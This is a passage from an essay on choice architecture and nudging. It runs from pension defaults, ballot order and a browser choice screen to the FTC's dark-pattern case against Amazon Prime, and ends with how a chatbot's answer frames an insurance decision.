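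This was not a randomised experiment, and other things changed at the same time. The firm also began to allow loans from the plan and added new investment funds, which Carroll and colleagues think made joining more attractive and so hid part of the effect. They can't separate the effect of asking everyone from the effect of using paper. They argue that the 1997 group did not join sooner only because anyone who missed the deadline had to wait until January. If that were the whole explanation, the two groups' enrolment rates should have been equal within a year, and they were not. The deadline also didn't seem to make people choose at random, since the 1997 group's savings rates varied less than the 1998 group's after allowing for age, pay, sex and marriage.

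An employer who read these results might adopt active choice because she wanted more of her staff to save. Like Carolyn in her cafeteria, she would be arranging a choice for its predictable effect. But an employee who ends up in the plan has ticked a box saying that she wants to be in it, so she can hardly complain that the employer took advantage of her inertia, though she might complain about the deadline. Choosing a method because it will produce a result one wants is therefore not enough to make the method objectionable. It also matters whether the method works by getting people to decide or by relying on their failure to do so.

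The firm still had a default for the roughly 5 per cent of new employees who never returned the form. It left them out of the plan, though it hadn't advertised that it would. Lichtenberg (2016) points out in *For Your Own Good* that a website can refuse to go on until the user answers, whereas people can always leave a box on a paper form blank. Somebody has to decide what a blank box means, so the inevitability argument is sound for people who don't answer. But they were about 5 per cent of new employees at this firm, while the choice between opt-in and automatic enrolment determined enrolment for at least 37 per cent at the firm Madrian and Shea studied.

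Lichtenberg also describes an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent of participants agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82 per cent remained donors. When participants had to choose, 79 per cent chose to donate. If the active choice is the best guide to what people want, the opt-out default moved about 3 people in 100 and the opt-in default moved 37. These participants weren't signing a real donor card, and people who have to answer may say yes because it sounds generous. Still, the result shows why it is misleading to say that every default influences people, because one default may lead to nearly the same choices as asking them directly, while another leads to very different ones.

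### Steering people who have to choose

Active choice can still involve steering. Koralus notes that the wording has to be suitably symmetrical, because people respond differently when asked whether to accept a plan than when asked whether to reject it. A form that uses both "accept" and "reject" still has to put one of them first.

Lichtenberg retells a story by the legal scholar William Simon about how the order and wording of advice can change a client's decision. Early in his career, Simon defended Mrs Jones, a housekeeper in her sixties whom the police had charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She had to decide whether to accept a plea bargain. Simon insisted that the decision was hers, went through the bargain's advantages and then its disadvantages, and ended by saying that accepting it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced lawyer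 then went through the same considerations, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last, gave slightly more detail about the small risk of jail, and left out the remark about justice. Mrs Jones accepted the bargain.

Mrs Jones may have been persuaded by the second lawyer's experience, or by the way he stared when he heard what she had decided, and one client proves very little. But Simon very nearly made the decision for her while leaving it to her, which is a fair warning that someone who leaves a decision to another person can still steer it.

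Parmer thinks many people follow a rule of thumb that tells them to do nothing if they don't know enough to decide. A default influences people who follow this rule. Active choice removes that influence because doing nothing is no longer an option. But someone who still doesn't know enough may fall back on another rule Parmer discusses, taking the first option that seems good enough. In that case, the employer has replaced the influence of the default with the influence of the order.

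Replacing the default with a yes-or-no question may still be worthwhile. The employer can put "yes" first on half the forms and "no" first on the other half, and compare the answers. If the order changes the decisions of 2 people in 100, where a default changed those of 37, she has removed most of her influence and knows roughly how much is left. She can't then justify returning to the default on the grounds that some influence is inevitable.

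A defender of nudging could reply that the employer is still choosing among opt-in, automatic enrolment and active choice, and knows what each will do. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that nobody can avoid choosing some way of enrolling people. They are right, but this only shows that the employer has to choose how much of the result will depend on her. A landlord also has to have some policy about entering his tenants' flats, but walking in whenever he likes is still less innocent than knocking.

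### What it costs to ask

If active choice is available and steers less, employers need a reason to use defaults. The obvious reason is that choosing takes time. Twenty such choices, at half an hour each, would take a new employee ten hours. Koralus accepts that people would run out of attention if they had to make every choice in their lives this way, and he sees something illiberal in making someone complete a questionnaire before she can get on with her day. Lichtenberg quotes the philosopher Sarah Conly, who hates having to review all her options for health insurance, pensions, mortgages and credit cards. Lichtenberg adds that almost nobody could judge them all well without relying on experts, even with enough time.

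Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of when active choice is worth this burden. In the model, leaving the default takes more effort on some days than others, so it can make sense to wait for a convenient day. Some employees also procrastinate, and keep waiting after it has stopped making sense. Active choice works best when employees procrastinate a lot and need very different savings rates. For example, a young single parent who is short of cash and a 55-year-old with no pension shouldn't both be saving 3 per cent. When most employees need the same rate, a default set at that rate is better. A default is also better when employees know much less about saving than the person who sets it.

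The economists therefore think active choice suits the decision about how much to save better than the decision about where to invest, which many people understand poorly. An employer could ask her staff to choose a savings rate and put the money in a cheap, broad fund unless they say otherwise. She could defend the default fund by arguing that most of them would choose badly or resent having to choose. That is a good defence, but it is no longer the inevitability argument, because she could have made everyone pick a fund and decided that this would burden them too much.

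She could also save people's attention without deciding for them, by adding a third box to the form that says "Enrol me at the rate the company suggests." Employees who are tired of forms could tick it quickly. They would be relying on the company's judgement, as they would under automatic enrolment, but they would have chosen to do so. This seems better than either a silent default or a long questionnaire for a decision as important as a pension, though it would be excessive for one as minor as the number of rings before a call goes to voicemail.

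Another option is to set a default that suits hardly anybody, so that procrastinators hurry to leave it. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, shows that this can sometimes be best. An employee who starts at a contribution rate of 3 per cent may stay there for years, while one who starts at a rate she can't stand will soon change it. The employer would be exploiting employees' dislike of the default to make them decide for themselves. That isn't obviously manipulative, but it leaves anyone who fails to act with a rate that probably suits them badly.

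Governments can leave the choice of default to employers. According to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans in the United States to enrol employees automatically and raise their contributions by default. Sunstein doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act matters here. Koralus replies that a government has to draw that distinction, whatever individuals do, because a government that treated everything it failed to prevent as its own doing would be totalitarian. Although this doesn't show that the law was a mistake, it does mean that Congress can't defend it by saying that it had to choose some default. An employer with a pension plan can say that, because it has to do something about people who never return the form, but Congress could have left employers to decide what.

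### How big are these effects in general?

Pension defaults are unusually powerful, and other nudges may do much less. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67 per cent of people who weren't nudged. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022), the source of the sceptical claim that Koralus cites, reanalysed the data and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The estimate fell to 0.04, which would reduce the 67 per cent to about 52 per cent.

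Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went missing. A different kind of evidence supports a similar but less drastic conclusion. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American organisations that test nudges for public bodies, including trials no journal had published. The average nudge in these records raised the share of people doing what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

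None of this shows that defaults are weak. Few of the trials in those records changed a default, and Maier and colleagues found signs that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing. An average across defaults, reminder letters and calorie labels is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Anyone considering a nudge should look at results for that particular kind, whether it is a pension default or a slogan on a poster.

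The averages also compare a nudge with whatever was there before, but the inevitability argument depends on how it compares with the least influential arrangement that the choice architect could reasonably use. The argument therefore covers a larger share of the influence of a weak nudge with no good alternative than of a strong nudge that the architect could easily replace.

### Does it help to tell people?

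An employer who keeps her default might try to weaken its influence by telling employees about it. Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal (2015) tested this kind of disclosure in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*. They asked people to complete hypothetical instructions for their medical care in case they became too ill to speak. The default kind of care varied between forms. They told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

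*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns et al., 2018) found much the same when people could give real money to climate protection. A default amount raised contributions, and telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change that effect. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest weakening, and neither study involved a pension. Still, designers should not assume that disclosing a default will remove its influence.

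These results support defenders of nudging by suggesting that defaults don't depend on deceit, but they are less reassuring about consent. If people follow a default they know about because they trust whoever set it, or don't care much either way, disclosure has served its purpose. But if they follow it because they still can't face the paperwork, knowing about the default hasn't made them any better able to resist it.

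Madrian and Shea's explanation suggests that an employer should tell her staff that 3 per cent is only a starting point and that many of them will need to save more. This would correct employees who had taken the figure as advice. It would do little for those who were putting off the decision, for whom a form with a deadline is more promising.

### Names on a ballot

A ballot paper has no default candidate, so everyone who votes has to make an active choice. But the names have to come in some order, and some voters favour the first one. Parmer describes the effect as small and well documented, and big enough to show up across a whole population. It could arise when someone who came to vote for a president finds that she also has to choose a county auditor, and takes the first name that doesn't put her off.

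Researchers can measure the effect of ballot order in places like Ohio, where the order changes from precinct to precinct. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races there and found order effects in about half. Being listed first was usually an advantage, worth 2.5 percentage points on average, and it mattered more when voters had less information, such as when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties.

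California draws the letters of the alphabet at random and lists candidates by that new alphabet. Ho and Imai (2008) used 24 years of these draws in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. In general elections, they found significant effects only for minor parties and nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where voters can't choose by party because all the candidates belong to the same one, every kind of candidate gained from being first. Ho and Imai estimate that the order might have changed the winner in roughly 9 per cent of the primaries they examined.

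A random draw makes the ballot order fair beforehand, but one candidate still gets the top place and keeps it. California therefore also rotates the names in statewide races. In each successive one of the state's 80 assembly districts, the first name moves to the bottom of the list and the others move up one place. For example, in a race with two candidates and 1,000 voters, Adams might have 480 firm supporters and Baker 490, while the other 30 people vote for whoever is listed first.

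| Ballot | Votes for Adams | Votes for Baker | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adams first on every ballot | 510 | 490 | Adams |
| Baker first on every ballot | 480 | 520 | Baker |
| Each first on half the ballots | 495 | 505 | Baker |

Ballot position decides 30 votes in every row. Rotation gives each candidate 15 of them, so the candidate with more firm supporters wins. With a single draw, Adams has an even chance of winning an election that he would otherwise lose. Meredith and Salant (2013), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found that candidates listed first in California's city council and school board elections were between 4 and 5 percentage points more likely to win office than they would have been without order effects.

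Rotation comes close to removing the harm because an election adds everyone's votes together, though the effect doesn't cancel out if the 30 voters all live in districts where Adams comes first. Randomizing doesn't work as well for pensions or cafeteria lunches, where individual outcomes aren't pooled. If a coin toss puts half of a company's employees in the plan and leaves half out, the average may look sensible, but each employee has to live on her own pension.

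### Shuffling browsers

In 2010, after a competition case brought by the European Commission, Microsoft began to show Windows users in Europe a screen for choosing a web browser. The five leading browsers were supposed to appear in random order. Rob Weir, a programmer at IBM, tested the page and found that each browser did not have an equal chance of appearing in each position. When he opened the page in Microsoft's own Internet Explorer, that browser came last about half the time, whereas a fair shuffle would have put it there one time in five.

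Microsoft had used a sorting routine that compares items two at a time, and had made the result of each comparison random. The resulting shuffle was biased. Suppose there are only three browsers, which can appear in six different orders, and the program tosses a coin three times to arrange them. Three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, which can't be divided equally among six orders, so some orders must come up more often than others. A correct shuffle picks one browser at random for first place, then one of the remaining browsers for second place, and so on until none is left. Microsoft soon replaced its code.

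The mistake apparently served nobody's purposes, and it doesn't look like a plot to promote Internet Explorer. But it shows that a designer can randomise badly, so she has to check a random order like any other design. Outsiders can check it too. Weir only had to load the page many times and count. Nobody could have found out by counting whether Max, the clerk on commission, read the fixed tariff first for the money. A published method of shuffling therefore gives some protection against designers whose motives nobody can see.

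The European Union's Digital Markets Act has since brought such screens back by requiring the largest technology companies to let people choose a browser and a search engine instead of accepting the ones that came with the device. On iPhones, Apple has people choose from a randomly ordered list of browsers, so neither a default nor a fixed order favours its own browser, Safari. Familiarity still favours Safari, because people may well choose the name they know.

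The shuffle is mainly fair to the companies that make the browsers, because each browser appears first about equally often across millions of phones. A user who takes whichever browser comes first is no better informed than before, and that browser may suit her badly. The shuffle resolves any complaint that Apple used her habits for its own benefit, but it doesn't help her choose.

### Is it silly to randomise?

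Ivanković and Moles quote Wilkinson's defence of randomisation, which is that with a random layout no person is "under anyone else's control". Position still determines some choices, but not according to anyone's wishes. A random draw achieves more than James does when he is busy and can't be bothered to move the counters, because anyone can see that the draw gave him no opportunity to favour the cake.

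The philosopher Kalle Grill replies that randomising may often be "silly". Ivanković and Moles agree, and doubt that it is always possible, asking, for example, what it would mean to randomise the layout of a park. Where it is possible, they argue, the designer faces a dilemma. If the draw is truly random, she has to accept any result, including a cafeteria layout that most prominently displays the iron-enriched dish that could seriously harm some customers. If she removes the harmful layouts first and draws from the rest, she is already designing. They also ask why, if she may remove layouts that do harm, she should not remove those that do no good.

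Somebody has to decide which options enter a random draw, and that person is exercising control. Apple's screen can't list every browser, and election officials can't print the name of everyone who would like to be mayor. But drawing lots for the order can still limit the designer's influence. Candidates get onto a ballot by meeting public conditions, such as collecting enough signatures, which apply to everybody and which a court can enforce. An official who applies those conditions and then draws lots influences the election much less than one who applies them and then puts her friend at the top.

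A cafeteria manager may remove a layout that does no good because serving decent lunches is part of her job. An election official may think that one of the candidates would make a useless mayor, but she shouldn't act on that opinion, because the voters are supposed to decide. Like Jones when he has to stand in somebody's way, she has a small power over a contest that isn't hers to settle, and she can avoid using it by drawing lots for the ballot order.

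Randomising enrolment in a pension plan would be silly. If an employer tossed a coin for each new employee, about half of those who never responded would be left out of the plan and might lose her contributions, just so she could say she hadn't chosen for them. She is allowed to want her staff to have pensions. If she is worried about imposing her own view, she can ask them what they want.

Ivanković and Moles could still say that a person who randomises knows what she is doing. An official who introduces rotation can predict that it will take an advantage away from candidates whose names begin with A. She has chosen that effect, and she can give every candidate the same justification for it. Suppose instead that another official keeps the alphabetical order because her party's candidate is called Abbott. She has changed nothing, and some name had to come first, but she could have rotated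 the names so that Abbott wasn't first on every ballot.

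## Amazon Prime's sign-up and cancellation pages: would the argument excuse too much?

The official who keeps Abbott at the top of the ballot can at least say that some name had to come first. A company can say much the same about its website, since a checkout page needs labelled buttons and customers will respond to whatever the company puts there. But if this argument clears Carolyn of manipulating students with fruit, it may also clear a company that gets people to pay for something they never meant to buy, in which case it excuses too much.

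Amazon is a good test because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained many of its internal documents. The agency sued in June 2023 over Prime, a membership that includes faster delivery and video streaming and cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) added more of the evidence that September. No court has ruled on most of its allegations.

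### The pages, according to the FTC

Amazon shoppers without Prime saw a page before checkout that they couldn't skip. In 2018 it had a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and a much less noticeable blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Clicking the button started a free trial of Prime, even if they then abandoned their purchase, and the trial became a paid membership after 30 days unless they cancelled. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom of the page.

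In another version of the checkout, Amazon preselected a delivery option that came with a trial. On phones, a panel with the sign-up button later covered the lower half of the screen, and the arrow that revealed the rest of the terms was right beside that button.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling on a computer took at least six, spread over four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, the title of Homer's long poem, and kept it largely unchanged in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023. The "End Membership" button only started the process. Customers then had to get past a review of the benefits they had used, offers of other payment plans, and warning icons near the option to cancel. Most of the buttons took them out of the process without ending their membership. The FTC alleges that Amazon's staff also had to send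 customers who phoned to the same pages, although the staff could have cancelled the memberships themselves. An internal working group reported that some customers left Iliad early, thinking they had finished cancelling.

The FTC calls designs like these dark patterns, meaning interfaces that benefit the designer by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make. Its most damaging allegations concern why Amazon kept them. In 2018, Amazon's researchers tested a button labelled "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks", and a price outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime department, whose performance Amazon judged by subscriber numbers, stopped the project. The next year, a senior executive allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon introduced clearer pages in the United States. Subscriptions fell again, and managers restored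 the old pages.

Dr Ames's patient could not tell from a recording whether she had picked her words to inform him or to get his signature. Amazon's intent is easier to infer, if the FTC has described its conduct correctly, because the company tried clearer wording and withdrew it when fewer people joined. But we can't tell from the fall in sign-ups how many customers had joined by mistake, because seeing the price may also have put off some people who would have been happy with Prime. Amazon had asked departing customers whether they ever meant to sign up, but the share who said no is redacted in the published complaint.

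### What the court found and what Amazon agreed to

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun decided part of the case before trial under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). According to Keller and Heckman's *Amazon to Pay Record $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*, when charges recur until the customer objects, ROSCA requires the seller to disclose all the important terms clearly, get the customer's express consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

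The court order reproduced in *Amazon FTC Settlement Information* records that Chun found one violation: Amazon took customers' billing information before disclosing all of Prime's terms. Amazon had argued that it disclosed the terms at the same moment it got consent to use the card for Prime. Courthouse News reports that Chun thought this argument conflicted with the wording of the Act. He left the jury to decide whether cancellation was "simple", according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

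Amazon settled on 25 September, before the jury could answer, early in a trial that Alston & Bird (2025) say both sides expected to last 30 days. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC says will compensate an estimated 35 million people. It must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the cost, the renewal terms and how to cancel, and let people cancel easily by the method they used to join. Amazon will pay for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds.

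Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as Willkie (2025) notes. In PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, a spokesman says the company and its executives "have always followed the law". Companies sometimes settle cases they might have won, so the size of the payment doesn't prove the rest of the FTC's account. The violation Chun did find also differs from the moral complaint, because a page could ask for a card number too early and still be clear to everyone who used it.

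### How many people such pages can move

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested the effects of similar designs by offering nearly 2,000 Americans a dubious identity-protection service with a monthly fee. One group saw plain buttons for accepting and declining. A second saw a mild design, which marked accepting as recommended and required extra steps to decline. A third saw an aggressive design, which also required them to sit through several screens of information and then answer a confusing question.

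| Design | Share who accepted | Extra acceptances per 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 11.3% | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 |

Unlike the aggressive design, the mild one didn't make people angry, yet it more than doubled acceptances. Customers may therefore punish only the companies that are more heavy-handed. In a second experiment, with more than 3,700 people, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles were especially effective, while messages urging people to act at once had no detectable effect. Raising the price of the service made little difference.

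Nobody in these experiments actually paid, and people may take less care with a survey than when they shop. Amazon's own tests used real customers and real charges, so they would be better evidence if the figures were public. But the experiments still show how to treat the claim that some design was necessary. The plain page was also a design, and it probably influenced some of the 11 who accepted. Another 15 or 31 accepted because of design features that no page needed.

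### What the law asks about

Most of the relevant laws don't require a regulator to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone.

| Rule | What a regulator must show | Is purpose necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to decide freely | No, purpose or effect is enough |
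| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or are likely to | No, objective or effect is enough |
| US law on deception | A claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice | No |
| US law on unfairness | A practice causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweigh | No |
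| ROSCA | A seller fails to disclose the terms, get consent or provide simple cancellation | No, though civil penalties require knowledge |

A complaint about a Prime subscription would probably fall under older European consumer law, where the likely effect on an average consumer matters. Article 25 seems to fit Prime because it mentions services that are harder to leave than to join, but it exempts practices that the older law already covers.

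The AI Act bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so purpose seems to matter again. The European Commission plays this down in its 2025 guidelines on the ban, saying that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker having planned it. The requirement of significant harm may be a greater obstacle to applying the ban, since a monthly charge of $14.99 might not meet it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent even the more serious harm that chatbots can do over months of conversation.

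In its 2026 work programme, the European Commission scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of the year. The Act would cover dark patterns and subscriptions, among other subjects, but would become law only if the European Parliament and national governments adopted it. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a step in making it. The ruling left ROSCA in force, so the case against Amazon could go on.

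Legislators have a practical reason for asking about effects. Anyone can load a page and see whether it mentions the price, but proving purpose may require a company's internal documents. The FTC alleges that Amazon handed over fewer than 9,000 documents in the first year of the investigation, and that the agency learned how much was missing only when Business Insider published leaked material. If the law had required proof of purpose, the case might have depended on that leak.

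But a law about effects doesn't settle whether purpose matters morally. Someone who accidentally designs a confusing page should fix it and perhaps pay refunds, but she doesn't seem to be a manipulator, and on most of the accounts that distinguished the four clerks, she wouldn't be one.

### Which reply defeats the company?

Suppose that the FTC's account is right and that Amazon answers, "Our pages had to have some design." A critic could object that Amazon knowingly used its customers' biases, but that objection would also condemn Carolyn's counter and Amazon's clearer pages of September 2020. Carolyn knows how students respond to what is at the front of a counter. Amazon tests its pages on real customers, so it meets the prediction condition at least as well as she does. It also knew what the clearer pages would do, and nobody thinks it wronged customers by using them.

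Ivanković and Moles would have the critic look at what the design promotes. Amazon wanted money from people who didn't want Prime, which is clearly a bad end. But Amazon could dispute that description and say it just wanted more subscribers, which is an ordinary business aim. The FTC alleges that Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, told designers that people who joined unknowingly would discover how good the programme was and stay. That is in effect a claim that Prime works like a pension default, and it may have been true for some customers.

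A charity could copy Amazon's page to raise money for mosquito nets. A button labelled "Get your FREE calendar" would start a monthly donation, with the explanation in small print at the bottom. The nets would save lives and the charity would keep nothing for itself, but donors would still have been tricked into giving. The good end might reduce the charity's blame, but it wouldn't make the button acceptable. So bad ends can't be the whole objection to Amazon's page.

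Deception explains the complaint about both buttons. Amazon had to put some label on its button, but it didn't have to mention the delivery and leave out the membership. The surgeon's two sentences, about the 90 who survive and the 10 who die, describe the same risk. "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and "Start your 30-day FREE trial" don't convey the same facts, because a customer learns that she is starting a trial only from the second.

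Deception doesn't account for the complaint of every customer who wanted to leave. A customer on the last page of Iliad may understand exactly what is happening and object to how much effort it takes to cancel. Amazon did need some way for people to cancel, and one extra click can protect somebody who pressed the wrong button, but it didn't need six clicks. In July 2022, the European Commission announced that Amazon would let customers in the EU cancel Prime in two clicks, about nine months before the company changed Iliad in the United States.

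Thaler and Sunstein could reply that Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process, was never a nudge, since they say in *Nudge* that a nudge must be easy to avoid. That is true by their definition, but the inevitability argument applies to anyone who has to decide how a choice is arranged, and Amazon had to decide how people would cancel. Defenders of the argument can keep it from excusing Iliad only by examining which parts of the design Amazon could have left out.

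| What the FTC alleges | What Amazon couldn't avoid | What it could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A button that mentions only free delivery | Some label | Mention the membership and its price |
| A faint link for refusing | Some way to refuse | Use a second button of equal size |
| A delivery option with a trial, selected in advance | Some list of delivery options | Select nothing, or an option without a trial |
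| Six clicks to leave | Some way to cancel | Ask for two |

So Amazon's defence of the sign-up pages fails because they were deceptive, and its defence of Iliad fails because Iliad made leaving burdensome. In both cases, Amazon added influence that a working page didn't need, as Jones did when he shoved his rival instead of just standing in somebody's way.

### What the argument would still excuse

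Suppose Amazon removed all of this. The sign-up page now has two buttons of equal size, "Join Prime" and "No thanks", with the price above both, and members can cancel in two clicks. Of 1,000 shoppers, 100 join if "Join Prime" is on the right and 90 join if it is on the left. One button has to be on the right, and Amazon puts "Join Prime" there because it wants the ten extra members.

Those ten shoppers have a complaint like the one against Max, who read out the fixed tariff first to earn the commission. Amazon could answer it by alternating the positions of the buttons, much as California rotates the order of its candidates. But the shoppers knew what they were joining and what it cost, and they can leave in a moment. If the inevitability argument excuses no more than this, it hardly excuses too much. Even here, it shows only that somebody had to decide which button went on the right, not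 that Amazon's motive was innocent.

### Can defenders of public nudges accept this?

People who set defaults can disclose them and make opting out easy, and most would want to. An employer who enrols her staff in a pension plan can tell them plainly that she has done so, how much it takes from their pay, and how to leave with one form. If she does, the replies to Amazon don't apply to her. They would apply if she announced the plan on page 40 of a handbook and made people post three letters to leave, even if the pension did them a lot of good.

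But a defender who replies that Amazon could have used a less influential page must apply the same test to public nudges. An employer who could have asked her staff to choose, for example, needs a reason for using a default instead.

Saving employees' time is a better reason than Amazon's because it benefits the people making the choice. Amazon would have borne most of the loss from clearer pages. A government that chose a confusing form because it brought in more revenue would have the same kind of reason as Amazon, even if it spent the money well.

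The defender therefore gives up the fifth line of the argument as a general claim, because having to choose some arrangement doesn't make every arrangement permissible. She keeps the narrower claim that people do nothing wrong merely by leaving in place the influence that remains after they have removed what they reasonably can.

### Setting public power against private power

Schmidt offers defenders another way to separate governments from companies. He takes seriously Hausman and Welch's worry about imposing one's will on others, and understands it in terms of what he calls alien control. A party has alien control over someone when it can influence that person's life in a way the person doesn't control. A man who asks his partner to lock up his sweets, and can get the key back with a day's notice, is not under alien control, because he sets the terms of his partner's power.

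Schmidt argues that citizens can control public nudges in a comparable way if officials propose them openly, give reasons, consult people and are open to challenge. Companies seldom explain their design choices, and they answer mainly to shareholders. He concludes that people who fear alien control should often want more public nudging, because it can limit private nudging. A government can replace a company's design, as with plain cigarette packets. It can also regulate the design, for example by requiring stricter default privacy settings, or counteract it, for example with traffic-light labels on food. Sometimes the threat of regulation is enough to make a company change its design.

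The obvious objection is that customers already control companies by taking their money elsewhere. Schmidt answers that a company can rarely tell from a lost sale which design people disliked, and that a nudge which brings in sales encourages the company to use more of them. This closely fits the FTC's account of Prime, in which subscriptions fell each time Amazon made its pages clearer, and managers took the fall as a reason to undo the change. Iliad weakens the objection further because it made leaving harder, and customers' ability to leave was supposed to keep the company in check.

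The point about threats has some support too. The FTC alleges that in early 2021 Lindsay mentioned "the risk of regulatory action in some countries" when he asked a colleague to look at the pages again. The agency issued its first formal demand for information that March, and it says Amazon decided on changes in or after a meeting in May. Amazon may have had other reasons for the changes, and the FTC has an interest in taking credit for them.

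The settlement, however, requires Amazon to tell customers the price, give them a clear way to refuse and let them cancel. Most of these requirements are not nudges, because the government isn't steering customers towards or away from Prime. The case therefore supports public control over how companies present choices better than it supports officials using the same techniques for public ends. Schmidt's argument covers both, but a critic of nudging could welcome the settlement and still reject every pension default.

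Democratic control also does less for an individual than for the public. Suppose a government proposed to fund museums through a pre-ticked box on everyone's tax return that took six screens to untick. Schmidt expects public debate to filter out schemes that violate widely shared standards, and it might well stop this one. If parliament passed it anyway, voters could vote the government out at the next election, but until then each taxpayer who didn't want to pay would have to get through the six screens.

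## A chatbot asked for advice

Amazon could test one sign-up page and then show it to millions of shoppers. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and usually nobody else reads it before they do. Suppose Rosa has to choose a health insurance plan by Friday. She pastes the details of three plans into a chatbot and asks which to take.

Each plan charges a premium, which Rosa pays whether or not she falls ill. It also has a deductible, the amount she must spend on treatment in a year before the insurer pays anything. In this simplified example, the insurer pays for everything after that.

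| Plan | Premiums for a year | Deductible | Most she could pay in a year | Covers her present doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | $1,800 | $6,000 | $7,800 | No |
| Birch | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Cedar | $4,800 | $500 | $5,300 | No |

Each plan is best on one measure. Alder has the lowest premiums, Cedar costs least in a year of serious illness, and only Birch lets Rosa keep her doctor. An answer that compares only premiums will favour Alder, even if it is accurate. The same problem arises on websites that sell insurance. InsuranceNewsNet's *How minor changes in choice architecture can improve health insurance product choices* describes research in which seemingly minor changes to an online marketplace greatly affected which policies people chose.

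### What the answer has to settle

The chatbot has to list the plans in some order, compare them on some points, describe their costs in some way, end its answer at some point, and either recommend a plan or not.

| What the answer settles | Could Rosa decide it? | Could the developer randomise it? | Could the answer show it two ways? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the plans | Yes, by asking for the cheapest first | Yes | Only one after the other |
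| Points of comparison | Only those she thinks of | Not sensibly | Yes, in a longer table |
| Wording of the costs | Yes, if she knows the alternatives | Yes | Yes, by the month and by the year |
| Length | Yes, after the first reply | Not sensibly | Yes, with a summary above the details |
| Whether to recommend | Yes, and she has asked for it | Not sensibly | No |

Wording is the easiest to deal with, because the chatbot can say in one line that Cedar costs $400 a month, or $4,800 a year. It could also draw a graph. *How Information Display Affects Health Insurance Decisions*, a trial registered for June 2026, was designed to compare four formats: a list of plan features, a simple graph, a detailed graph of possible costs, and a set of scenarios.

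Letting Rosa choose the points of comparison is much harder. She can say what matters to her, but she may not know that a cheap plan can exclude her doctor. If the chatbot waits for her to mention doctors, it leaves out a fact that might decide her choice. If it mentions everything that could matter to anyone, she gets ten pages and stops reading. The inevitability argument is strongest here, because somebody or something has to select the points, and a random selection would be worse than a careful one.

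The recommendation is different because Rosa asked for one, while Carolyn's customers only came in for lunch. "Take Birch, because it's the only plan that covers your doctor" gives Rosa a reason she can check and reject, so it needn't be manipulative. A lopsided comparison that ends by telling her the decision is hers could steer her more, as the young lawyer nearly steered his client on the plea bargain.

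A recommendation can save time, but it can also change what people think they want. Kate Bundorf and her co-authors ran an experiment in which people choosing insurance got information about the plans, and some also got a recommendation from an algorithm. This help made people more likely to switch plans and to pick one that lowered their total spending on drugs, and the effect was stronger when it included a recommendation. The economists' explanation is that people are unsure how much they care about each feature of a plan, and that expert advice changes their beliefs about this. If Rosa is like them, the chatbot can't simply find out what she wants and match a plan to it, because its answer will partly shape her view of what she wants.

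### The order that the model reads

The model behind the chatbot has already read the plans in a different order from the one Rosa sees. If she happened to paste Cedar first, this could affect which plan it recommends. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI systems that shop on people's behalf, reports that they picked the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent where the other cues were weak. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports that a hotel listed fifth was 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one listed first. Most of the models tested barely responded to the order, but for one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, being listed first increased the likelihood of recommendation by about 26 points.

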